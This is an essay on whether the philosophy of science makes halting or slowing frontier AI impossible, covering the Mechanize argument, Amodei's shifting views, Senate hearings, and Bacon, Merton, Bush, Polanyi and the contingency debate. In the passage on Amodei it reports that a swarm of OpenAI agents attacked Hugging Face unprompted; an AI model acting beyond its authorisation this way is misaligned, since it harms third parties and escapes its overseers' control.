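# Do modern philosophies of science make it impossible to halt or slow the development of powerful AI?

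## The claim that powerful AI cannot be stopped

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable general AI systems, known in the field as frontier AI. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually some heads of those companies have asked for this work to slow down or stop. A common reply is that nobody can slow or stop it.

People who claim that powerful AI cannot be stopped often draw on the philosophy of science, the field that studies how scientific knowledge grows and who ought to direct it. Some hold that discoveries come in an order nobody chose. Others hold that research is unpredictable, so nobody can sensibly forbid any of it in advance. There is also a long tradition of thinking that scientists, not outside authorities, should choose what they study (the autonomy of science). People usually combine these ideas with simpler arguments about competition and how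 easily software spreads.

All of them are arguments against restraint, meaning any deliberate choice to forgo, delay or slow the pursuit of a technology that people could pursue. Whether restraint is possible is a separate question from whether it would be wise, though writers on both sides tend to argue the two together.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil give the fullest recent statement of the claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can delay the water with barriers, but it will still reach the valley floor. Their reasoning has five steps.

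1. Every technology has prerequisites. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Inventions therefore form a tree of dependencies, which people discover and do not design.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, often from several people at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, neither knowing of the other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. For AI, the authors infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
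3. Isolated societies arrive at the same technologies. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. The authors conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. When a technology brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and nothing else can replace it, attempts to prevent it fail. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many states built them.
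5. AI is a technology of this kind. A machine can in principle perform any task, so a country that goes without AI will fall far behind the others.

They conclude from this that machines will eventually do all human jobs, and that the only real choice is whether to speed this up or leave it to someone else.

The three authors have a stake in the conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks such as debugging an application, and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. Its long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work. The founding notice, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), measures the market by the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that does research on AI, and Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu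 a traitor when he announced the company. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a convenient belief for a firm that earns its money by bringing full automation closer, which is a reason to examine the examples closely.

The argument is also more modest than its title suggests. Barnett and colleagues write that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use "may be possible", but they think humanity cannot forgo it entirely. They also argue at length that delay would be a mistake because it would hold back medical cures and material abundance, an argument they would not need if delay were impossible. Human cloning looks like a technology that the world has declined to develop, but they answer that it became feasible only about one human generation ago, which is too recent to tell. By that standard, a thirty-year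 halt to AI would not refute their thesis.

Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Prerequisites, simultaneous invention and convergence describe what happens when people are looking for something and nobody is trying to stop them. Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium. The fact that both found the same process is good evidence that a third chemist would have found it if they had failed, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened if governments had forbidden the search. Prerequisites also depend partly on people's choices. The computing power of 2020 existed because firms had paid for it, and a government that wanted to delay the next model could try to restrict the supply.

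The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step, for which the historical evidence is mixed. Besides nuclear weapons, the paper cites Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s. In these last three cases, the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to contain its spread, not prevent its development. The paper also sets aside two cases that go against it, nuclear power because it had substitutes and cloning because its advantages would take decades or centuries to arrive. Both explanations may be right, but they were offered after the outcome was known. The rule can predict outcomes only if someone can identify beforehand which technologies are irreplaceable enough for it to apply.

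### Five meanings of "impossible"

The Mechanize essay gives at least two reasons why restraint might fail without distinguishing between them, and other writers add more. These reasons would rule out different kinds of restraint.

One version of the claim is that the course of knowledge is fixed. Because nature has a certain structure and some discoveries depend on others, anyone who keeps looking will find roughly the same things in roughly the same order. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, comes close to this view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or even from the control of fire. If he is right, nobody can prevent the discovery forever while people keep searching, but that does not determine when it will happen.

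The argument from rivalry does not depend on whether knowledge could have developed differently. Each company or state might prefer that everyone stop, but continue because it expects the others to. Amodei argues in the same essay that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* cites a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was open to slowing down but feared that competitors would not coordinate. This kind of impossibility depends on circumstances. Amodei thinks authoritarian states would refuse to stop because of the technology's value "together with the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", so a workable mechanism would remove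 part of the obstacle.

Another obstacle is that forbidding dangerous research requires someone to identify it before the results that would show the danger exist. Amodei gives a small example from his own company, Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for itself as its models grow more capable. He writes that Anthropic found "over and over again" that it had drawn lines which seemed important at the time but looked silly later. He does not conclude that rules are useless, and he supports legislation. A general slowdown also requires much less foresight than a ban on one dangerous line of work, because it does not depend on picking out the dangerous part.

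Some people who say powerful AI cannot be stopped mean that it should not be, because the norms of science forbid interference. They hold that outsiders should not tell scientists what to study, and that social and moral values should play no part in judging whether a scientific claim is supported (philosophers call this second norm the value-free ideal). If these norms are sound, restraining AI development would be wrong, and scientists who believe in them might resist. But governments often break sound norms, so the norms alone do not make restraint impossible.

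Finally, science may be too dispersed to control. Results appear in journals, researchers move between countries, and software costs almost nothing to copy. According to Barnett and colleagues, the encryption controls of the 1990s failed within five years because the programs spread over the internet. This argument is strongest for knowledge that is already public. It is weaker when the next step requires something scarce. Amodei thinks advanced chips and the machines that make them are scarce enough that democracies could slow authoritarian states by a few years by withholding them.

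### Slowing, pausing, halting, renouncing

"Stopping AI" can mean several different acts, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. Slowing means reducing the rate of progress. A pause is a stop with an expected end, and a moratorium is a pause on a defined kind of research, agreed by the parties or imposed by an authority. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes the best-known request for an AI pause, a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

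A halt has no set end, although the people who call one may still hope to resume. Renunciation is a stop meant to be permanent. Amodei mentions an example in a footnote. Some 25 years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in an essay that humanity practise "relinquishment" of whole areas of technology. Amodei admired the essay but thought the remedy too broad.

Redirection moves effort from one line of research to another without reducing the total. Many people hope to redirect AI research towards tools that help workers and away from agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues call this a false choice. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, they argue, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, so robots will outcompete cleaners in the long run. This argument is based on cost and assumes that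 buyers will be free to choose the cheaper option. Taxes, licences and liability rules can all affect that choice.

Between January and September 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI, but he continued to reject stopping it. In January he called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" the technology untenable, and allowed only for a slight moderation. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, but added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" and, a few lines later, asked for a slowdown. The November position is consistent, because slowing development does not require stopping it. He gave two reasons for changing his mind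 about slowing: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, without anyone asking them to. Neither reason concerns the order in which discoveries come. His view of what was feasible had depended, at least in part, on what companies and governments were willing to do.

The effect of restraint also depends on whether it applies to research into how methods work, the development of a particular system, or that system's deployment. Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, thought research was unlikely to slow but said that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The 2023 open letter sought to limit development by asking laboratories not to train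 certain models. A limit on public release is easier to check than a limit on research, but it would do little about the first of Amodei's worries, because the work of using AI to build better AI happens inside the companies.

### The belief in politics

If the people with the power to restrain AI believe that restraint is impossible, their belief can help make it so. Leach looked for such beliefs in six hearings on AI oversight held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recordings. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped passages of one to six lines of testimony by theme, and wrote memos on recurring ideas about AI. The three that stood out were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies build it in the service of national values.

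The witnesses and senators who spoke of inevitability meant different things by it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same image and added that AI was "exploding" globally. Altman never called AI inevitable, but he described his company's options as releasing systems gradually or building a very powerful one in secret and dropping it on the world. He did not mention the option of not building it. He also asked that new laws not stop researchers who work on a smaller scale. Leach takes this as a way of making commercial development look like a scientific pursuit, so that it would be protected by scientific freedom.

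Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach reads this as faith in technological inevitability, but Blumenthal's words fit a narrower claim, that no law restrained the competitors. As chairman, he was better placed than almost anyone to propose such a law.

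Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. Both claims can be true if regulation would hold back American firms while foreign firms carried on. A witness who makes both claims therefore needs the argument from rivalry, because the arguments from dispersal and from a fixed course of knowledge don't reconcile them.

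The study shows a senior legislator giving the belief as his reason for setting a pause aside, but it does not measure how the belief affected legislation. Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, and set out to find narratives that favour the industry. The claim that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented technology companies is also too strong. Leach's own list places eight of the 21 in the industry alone and gives five more a partial or former tie to it. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause, so the senators heard from people who thought a pause was feasible.

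People outside the AI industry and its allies also describe the future as fixed. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will wipe out humanity, one is from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI, and one is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on the harm that AI does now. They argue that each manifesto treats the future as settled unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. "Determinism" is a loose word for this, since a forecast with an "unless" in it leaves room for choice, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a global off switch, which makes sense only if people can stop. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents in China, the United States, France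 and Germany all portray AI as inevitable. They leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

Different evidence bears on each meaning of "impossible". Counts of independent discoveries and the philosophical dispute over whether science could have gone another way bear on whether science follows a fixed course. Formal models of races and the record of states that did or did not give up weapons are the evidence on rivalry. Past bans and pauses, such as those on cloning, show how well people have judged in advance what to forbid. People can argue about what the norms of science permit, but they cannot settle it by measurement. Dispersal is the easiest to measure, because economists can compare a field that governments restricted with similar fields they left alone.

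## Whether philosophies of science forbid restraining research

Anyone who holds that the norms of science rule out restraining research has to name the norm that does so. The usual candidates come from a few classic texts by writers who mostly wanted more research and less interference with it. But these writers conceded more than their admirers tend to remember about whether a society may decline to pursue a line of research.

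### Bacon and Merton

The English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon made the oldest of these arguments. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he held that the goal of science is to give human life new discoveries and powers, and that people can command nature only by learning its causes. He anticipated the objection that people would use these powers for evil, and replied that one could object to courage, strength and wealth on the same ground, and that reason and religion would govern how people used the new powers.

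However, Bacon did not completely trust people with knowledge. In *New Atlantis*, his unfinished story about an island with a great research institute, the institute's fellows meet to decide which of their inventions to publish. They swear an oath to conceal the rest, and keep some secret even from the state. The fellows investigate whatever they can and restrict only what they disclose, so the story is a precedent for limiting disclosure but not research.

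Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, gave the standard account of what scientists expect of one another. Robert Merton was an American sociologist writing in wartime, when he thought attacks on science had forced scientists to justify their work again after a long period of security. He described four norms:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
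- "Communism" (the quotation marks are Merton's): findings belong to the community, and the discoverer gets credit but no ownership.
- Disinterestedness: the institution discourages scientists from bending results to suit themselves. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton meant this as a feature of the institution, not of individual scientists.
- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgement and test beliefs by logic and evidence, including beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

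None of Merton's four norms governs which subjects scientists study. A physicist who refuses to work on weapons breaks no norm, and neither does a parliament that refuses to fund them. Secrecy does violate the norm of communism, so that norm conflicts with the kind of restraint that Bacon's fellows practised. Organized skepticism conflicts with exempting beliefs from scrutiny, but someone can oppose building a machine without doing that.

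Merton was also describing rules that scientists feel bound by, and these do not determine what a government may do. In an earlier essay (1938), he observed that scientists insist on the purity of their work partly to keep church, business and state from taking it over. He added that the belief that science benefits everyone in the long run gives scientists a reason to carry on but is not a statement of fact.

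### Public money and self-government

In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, how the country should support science in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) answered that progress on a broad front comes from "the free play of free intellects" who choose their own subjects. He proposed a national foundation that would give public money to universities and leave them in control of policy, staff, and the method and scope of research. Carnegie Science, which Bush headed at the time, describes his combination of public funding, independently run research and merit review as the template for American science policy for the rest of the century.

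People who cite Bush in defence of the autonomy of science tend to leave out that he wanted his proposed foundation to be responsible to the President and Congress, and one of its divisions to support long-range military research. He made that responsibility the fifth of his five principles for the foundation, and thought it necessary for a proper relationship between science and democracy. He also accepted that some wartime findings had to stay secret, though he wanted most of them published.

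Elected politicians then insisted on more control than Bush had offered. President Truman vetoed a 1947 bill to create the National Science Foundation because it put the foundation too far beyond the president's control. The foundation was created in 1950. Gil (2024), who chaired its board when he wrote *Connected Horizons*, says there that its remit and independence were "greatly diminished" compared with Bush's plan. The resulting bargain discourages politicians from telling a university how to do its research, but it doesn't entitle any field to funding.

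Bush also treated the speed of science as dependent on public decisions. He wrote that the advance on any frontier would be rapid or slow depending on the number of trained scientists exploring it. He estimated that the country had lost about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology to the war, and that by 1955 it would be short of about 17,000 advanced degrees. He meant these figures as a warning, but they also describe an unintended slowing of science. The government had taken students out of the universities to fight, and Bush, its chief science administrator, expected research to suffer for a decade.

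The White House has since rejected part of the bargain. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios 2026), a report to President Trump modelled on Bush's, argues that the government had been too passive, paying for basic research and trusting that national strength would follow while competitors turned American discoveries into products. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wants the government to set goals and clear away regulation, so he does not favour restraint.

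He nevertheless rejects the idea that technology develops on a fixed schedule. He attributes the Moon landing to national will, and the stalling of American nuclear power to regulatory choices rather than any failure of the physics. Competition may oblige nations to adopt AI, he writes, but it does not determine how they do so, "or even necessarily when". Officials who want to speed research up and campaigners who want to slow it down both have to assume that policy can change the timing of a technology, and his report would have little point otherwise.

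The argument from autonomy applies less to corporate research. Kratsios reports that American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from a corporate laboratory. Bush's bargain was between the state and the universities, but in a company, managers choose the projects and can cancel them. Scientists who work on frontier AI have therefore mostly given their employers the autonomy that Bush wanted to preserve, and a law limiting what those employers may build would not take it from the scientists.

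### Polanyi on killing and shaping science

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, was one of the most forceful opponents of directing science from outside. Polanyi (1962) begins *The Republic of Science* by comparing two kinds of joint work. Women shelling peas together would shell just as many if each sat in a separate room. But people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle need to work in sight of one another, because each piece one helper fits shows the others what they can try next.

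Polanyi thinks scientists are like a team assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Each scientist reads what others have published, chooses the problem that best suits his abilities, and publishes a result that changes what everyone else can usefully do. Polanyi calls this mutual adjustment and compares it to a market, with published results playing the role of prices. If a director assigned the work, he argues, the team would be limited to what one person could see, and scientific progress would come "virtually to a standstill".

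Authority in this system lies with what Polanyi calls scientific opinion, not with a single head. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, including the fields next to his own, but these judgements overlap and so carry common standards from astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion determines who gets a university post, which papers appear and where grants go.

Polanyi's other argument is that scientists cannot foresee the uses of their research. In January 1945 someone asked him and Bertrand Russell on a BBC programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, and Polanyi took its energy to be an application of Einstein's equation relating mass and energy. If two educated men could not foresee this forty years after the theory appeared, he argued, Einstein could hardly have taken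 it into account when he began. Polanyi therefore considered the aim of guiding science towards social benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

Polanyi did not think it impossible to stop science. He wrote that people might come to abhor its progress and stop all research or whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics for 25 years. In his best-known sentence, he wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." On this view, people can halt or even renounce research, but they cannot redirect it. They can also slow it, although Polanyi did not discuss slowing as a policy. He warned that scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems if they could not learn of each other's results, and that central direction would nearly paralyse them. Both warnings also describe ways to slow research.

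The Soviet example only partly supports Polanyi. The Soviet government ended its own country's contribution to genetics, but geneticists in other countries carried on. His word "mutilate" also implies harm to neighbouring fields, which lose results they would have built on. Anyone who wants to stop a branch of research has to accept some of this damage, and how much depends on how closely the fields are connected.

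Polanyi's evidence against steering science is weaker than his theory. When he and Russell failed to think of a use for relativity, the American government was months away from testing the atomic bomb, the single purpose of a centrally commanded project. People inside the project knew what they were making. The example shows that nobody could have foreseen the bomb in 1905, but it does not show that foresight was still impossible in 1945. Polanyi also allowed that scientists may willingly take on public tasks in an emergency, and he expressly set aside the "vast amount" of research in industrial and government laboratories. His argument therefore does not cover the kind of laboratory that builds frontier AI.

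Polanyi also cites an episode in Britain to show that no central authority can improve on what scientists do spontaneously. In 1945 the committee that distributed public money to universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. After a year the Society sent the universities a circular recommending seven new schools of research, which they largely ignored. But the Society was only giving advice, and it was trying to add subjects. Its failure is little evidence about whether an authority with legal powers could stop research.

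Polanyi also describes scientists closing off lines of research themselves. Few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception, he notes, and colleagues would discourage anyone who wanted to test again whether organisms inherit acquired characteristics. He thinks funders should cut grants to fields whose scientific yield is low. In these cases scientists judge plausibility and merit, not danger, and Polanyi would have objected to adding danger to the criteria. But his objection would be to the reason for restricting research, since referees and appointment committees already have the power to deny support to a line of work.

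### The value-free ideal

Philosophers have long debated whether science should be free of values. Most philosophers now use the formulation of this ideal from Heather Douglas's history of the debate, which Elliott quotes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*. It requires value judgements "internal to science", those that scientists make in evaluating and accepting results, to be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". People sometimes read the ideal more broadly, to mean that morality has no place in science at all.

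The definition is a rule about how scientists ought to reason, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it. It allows epistemic values, such as a theory's explanatory power and scope, and social and ethical values may still decide which hypotheses scientists investigate. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, adds that many defenders of the ideal let these values influence which questions scientists choose, and that people on both sides widely accept ethical limits on methods, such as protections for human subjects. A scientist can therefore hold the ideal strictly and still support a ban on a line of research or leave an experiment undone, though she could not call a result false because she disliked its consequences.

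Most specialists now reject the ideal even in this limited form, according to Elliott and Brown, who both argue against it. The most influential objection is Douglas's argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Suppose toxicologists must decide whether a chemical causes cancer. If they wrongly call it dangerous, industry bears needless costs, and if they wrongly call it safe, people die. Evidence never removes the risk of error, so the toxicologists have to decide how much evidence is enough.

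Brown argues that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as other people, so they must consider the predictable consequences of their errors. On this argument, weighing social consequences requires social values. The toxicologists make this judgement while assessing the evidence, the stage from which the ideal excludes such values.

Defenders reply that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let officials decide what to do about it. Brown answers that the stated probability is itself uncertain, so a scientist who asserts it takes a further risk of error. He adds that researchers make many choices about collecting and interpreting data before any official sees the result, and they cannot refer every choice to someone else. A scientist who hedges enough to avoid all risk of error, he argues, will have little to tell the official. Brown grants that hedging is sometimes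 right but thinks deciding how much to hedge requires a value judgement.

This dispute matters to restraint only when someone has to decide whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify it. A scientist who accepts the ideal would report thin evidence as thin and leave the government to decide whether to act on it. One who follows Douglas may ask for less evidence before calling a technology dangerous, if a false assurance of safety would do much more harm than a false alarm. The government can choose restraint in either case.

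### Arguments for limits

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal was the leading advocate of planned science in Polanyi's day. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939) he argued that society wasted research by leaving it unorganised, and that scientists should plan it to meet human needs. Polanyi recalls that the Association of Scientific Workers, meeting in London in January 1943, resolved that scientists would no longer conduct research as an end in itself. Fehér, a Hungarian philosopher of science, attributes the movement for planned science partly to humanitarian feeling and partly to illusions about how well it worked in the Soviet Union.

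Bernal wanted to redirect research, and he also wanted Britain to spend far more on it. Both sides in the quarrel between freedom and planning therefore hoped for faster progress, and they had little reason to ask whether society might do better with less of some kinds of science.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and near consequences because human action did not reach much further. He argued that modern technology can affect people centuries from now, and that the power to act has grown faster than the ability to predict. He therefore proposed that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. This means giving a forecast of disaster more weight than an equally plausible forecast of benefit, and never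 gambling with humanity's existence.

In a 1976 essay, Jonas had also attacked the usual defence of free inquiry. He argued that people grant scientists freedom because thinking harms nobody, but modern scientists learn by acting, so their experiments fall under the same rules as any other action. This seems right for research in which scientists build the thing they study. His rule about forecasts is harder to apply, because forgoing a technology can also end in disaster, and then both forecasts are frightening. The rule gives the clearest guidance when only one choice could end human life.

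In 1978, three years after biologists met at Asilomar to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to the limits of scientific inquiry. The American molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued there that scientists take it on faith that nature has set no traps for them and that society can absorb whatever they find. He asked whether some knowledge might be inopportune, a word he preferred to "forbidden". His examples were research on ageing, attempts to contact alien civilisations, and easier ways of separating isotopes, which would help people make bombs.

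Nearly fifty years later, ageing research and the search for aliens have not done the harm he feared. His worry about isotopes looks better founded, because gas centrifuges, which use much less energy than the main wartime method of enriching uranium, helped Pakistan obtain nuclear weapons.

The biologist David Baltimore, who had recently won a Nobel Prize, replied in the same issue. He thought nobody could predict basic research well enough to choose which parts to forbid. He also thought scientists should direct it, but accepted that society must determine its pace. This position is close to Polanyi's, and the concession about pace is important from a defender of autonomy because it leaves room for a general slowdown.

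In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher proposed a democratic standard for choosing research topics. He called science well ordered when its agenda matches what representatives of all points of view would choose after learning what the research could offer and hearing each other's needs. He did not rely on real votes, because voters may be ignorant or selfish. The standard allows the ideal group to decide against a project, though no institution can directly observe what that hypothetical group would decide.

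Kitcher also discussed research into whether some races or sexes are naturally less able than others. He thought scientists could have a duty not to do this research where prejudice makes people overrate weak evidence for such claims and the resulting beliefs harm people who are already worse off. But he opposed a legal ban, because the public would take it as proof that the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth.

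Douglas derives scientists' duties more directly, from the ordinary moral view that people are to blame if they knowingly impose unreasonable risks or miss risks that a reasonable person would have noticed. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that scientists are not exempt, because knowledge is valuable but does not override everything else. They are responsible only for foreseeing what their peers could reasonably foresee, so the duty would not have applied to Einstein in 1905. Scientists who do not want to weigh these consequences could let outsiders do it, but the outsiders would then need a say in the research. Scientists who claim autonomy, usually as an argument against restraint, therefore become responsible for restraining themselves.

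### Knowledge as protection

Optimists answer that ignorance is dangerous too. The physicist David Deutsch argues this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and Human Progress, a website that campaigns for a favourable view of technology, has published an essay applying the argument to AI. Deutsch points out that winter nights in Oxfordshire would kill an unprotected person within hours. People survive there because they have clothes, houses, farms and hospitals, all of which people had to learn to make. According to the essay, more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, and many died of problems that the right knowledge would have solved.

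The argument is partly a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2019 compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people who keep drawing may eventually find one. Deutsch objects that each white ball drawn "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because knowledge gained in one place supplies defences against dangers elsewhere. The essay concludes that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity could probably also discover and prevent countless other threats.

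If Deutsch is right about the white balls, permanently giving up science would be a disaster. His argument is much weaker against a pause. The essay's main example of a natural threat is the asteroid that killed most species 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen about once every 66 million years, the chance of one during a ten-year delay is less than one in six million. Diseases are a better example for the optimists, because they kill people every year, and those who die while a cure is delayed can't be saved later.

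The order of discoveries also matters. A vaccine helps only if it arrives before the epidemic, so someone who accepts everything Deutsch says about knowledge may still want the defences first and the dangerous capability later. The optimists reply that nobody can know the order in advance, a version of the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that people cannot predict future knowledge. That is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but people can still foresee some dangers. In any case, Deutsch's argument is about whether restraint would be wise, not whether people could carry it out.

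### Freedom of research in law

Some countries have made the autonomy of science a legal right. The broadest international version is Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966. States that join the covenant undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The article also recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a government that delays a useful technology may have to justify the delay to patients as well as to scientists.

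Article 4 of the covenant also allows a state to restrict these rights by law if the restriction is compatible with their nature and serves only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In its 2020 explanation of how this applies to science, the committee that monitors the covenant endorsed precaution where research or its applications might cause unacceptable harm and full scientific certainty is lacking, but warned that precaution should not become a barrier to scientific progress.

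Germany's written protection of research is stronger. Under Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, art and science, research and teaching are free. General laws can limit free speech, which the same article protects, but parliament may restrict research only to protect another constitutional value, such as human dignity, life or the natural environment.

German lawmakers have still imposed severe limits on research. A 1990 act makes it a crime to create a human embryo for research. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, including rules that affected researchers. It reasoned that the legislature had a special duty of care because scientists had not yet established the long-term effects. Polanyi, by contrast, had treated uncertainty as a reason to leave scientists alone.

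The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 15 does not bind the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. A company there challenging a limit on research would probably rely on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that this guarantee covers computer source code, which helps a researcher who wants to publish a program more than a company that wants to train a model.

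## Whether science and technology could have taken another course

Governments can override the norms of science but not nature. If nature determines what scientists find, and technology follows from those findings, restraint might fail even if everyone wanted it. Philosophers have argued about whether each condition holds, mostly in separate debates.

### Would any successful science resemble ours?

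The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the debate about science its vocabulary in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). He called people "inevitabilists" if they think that any successful physics would have turned out much like ours. Their opponents, the contingentists, think that scientists could have built a different physics that worked just as well. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), Hacking asked more precisely whether, if our results are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least imply the same results.

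Hacking's main example comes from particle physics. In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), Andrew Pickering argued that physicists in the early 1970s could have continued to make progress with their older theories and detectors, and that physics would then have done without quarks, the particles that make up protons. He bases this argument on how experimenters work, and does not deny that quarks exist. Equipment rarely behaves as experimenters expect, and when it doesn't, they can change the theory, their account of how the equipment works, or the equipment itself. They keep adjusting until all three fit together and other groups can get the same results. Pickering thinks that several such fits were possible and that nothing determined beforehand which one physicists would reach.

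According to Hacking, most physicists find the idea that science could have taken another course ridiculous. Sheldon Glashow wrote that any intelligent alien would have arrived at our system for explaining protons and supernovae. Steven Weinberg expected that if we ever translated aliens' scientific works, we would find the same laws in them. Hacking doubts that this test could fail, because a translator might recognise alien writing as physics only if it resembled ours. He also quotes Richard Feynman, who pointed out that three versions of the law of gravitation have identical consequences but are far from equivalent for a physicist trying to guess new laws. Two sciences with the same consequences could therefore lead physicists to guess different laws later.

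Historians have tried to supply real alternatives. Gregory Radick argues that the work of W. F. R. Weldon, an English zoologist who studied inheritance by measuring variation in populations, could have grown into a serious rival to Mendel's genetics. But an inevitabilist can always answer that scientists dropped the alternative for good reasons, or that it would have led nowhere. Kinzel, in *State of the field*, concludes that no amount of such evidence will convince a determined opponent. Even two mature rival sciences side by side would not be enough, because somebody might reconcile them later. Contingentists reply that building a rival science takes a whole community of scientists, so it is unfair to demand one from a philosopher. They also object that the burden of proof is placed on them. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*,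 notes that scholars often treat inevitabilism as the default until someone refutes it.

According to the philosopher Léna Soler, a serious contingentist must claim that an alternative science would be irreconcilable with ours, and the dispute will eventually depend on whether the two would converge in the long run. *Other Histories, Other Sciences* points out that there are positions in between, such as the view that the end results of inquiry are inevitable but the paths to them are not. For a government that wants to delay a development, it may be enough that the path can change.

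### Why somebody has to ask

Inevitabilists claim that if people did successful physics, it would turn out something like ours, not that science had to happen. Hacking says they accept that we "could have stayed with Zen", and he adds that funding for high-energy physics might have ended in 1946. Kinzel observes that even Weinberg, the boldest inevitabilist in the debate, accepted that a collapse of public support could end research in particle physics. Weinberg had good reason to accept this, since in 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas for which he had campaigned.

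The inevitabilist therefore claims that if anyone asks this question, they will get this answer. That can be true even if nobody ever asks the question. A compound's boiling point is the same whether or not a chemist measures it, but to measure it, a chemist has to make the compound and heat it. A ban on the experiment would not change the boiling point, but it would keep people from learning it.

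An inevitabilist who wants to use this as an argument against restraint must also assume that somebody is bound to ask the question. Hacking notes that Glashow assumes this when he supposes that the aliens would want protons explained. The assumption is reasonable for very broad questions, such as what matter is made of, but less so for questions that cost billions of dollars to investigate. In either case it is a claim about people's motives and budgets, which physics cannot settle.

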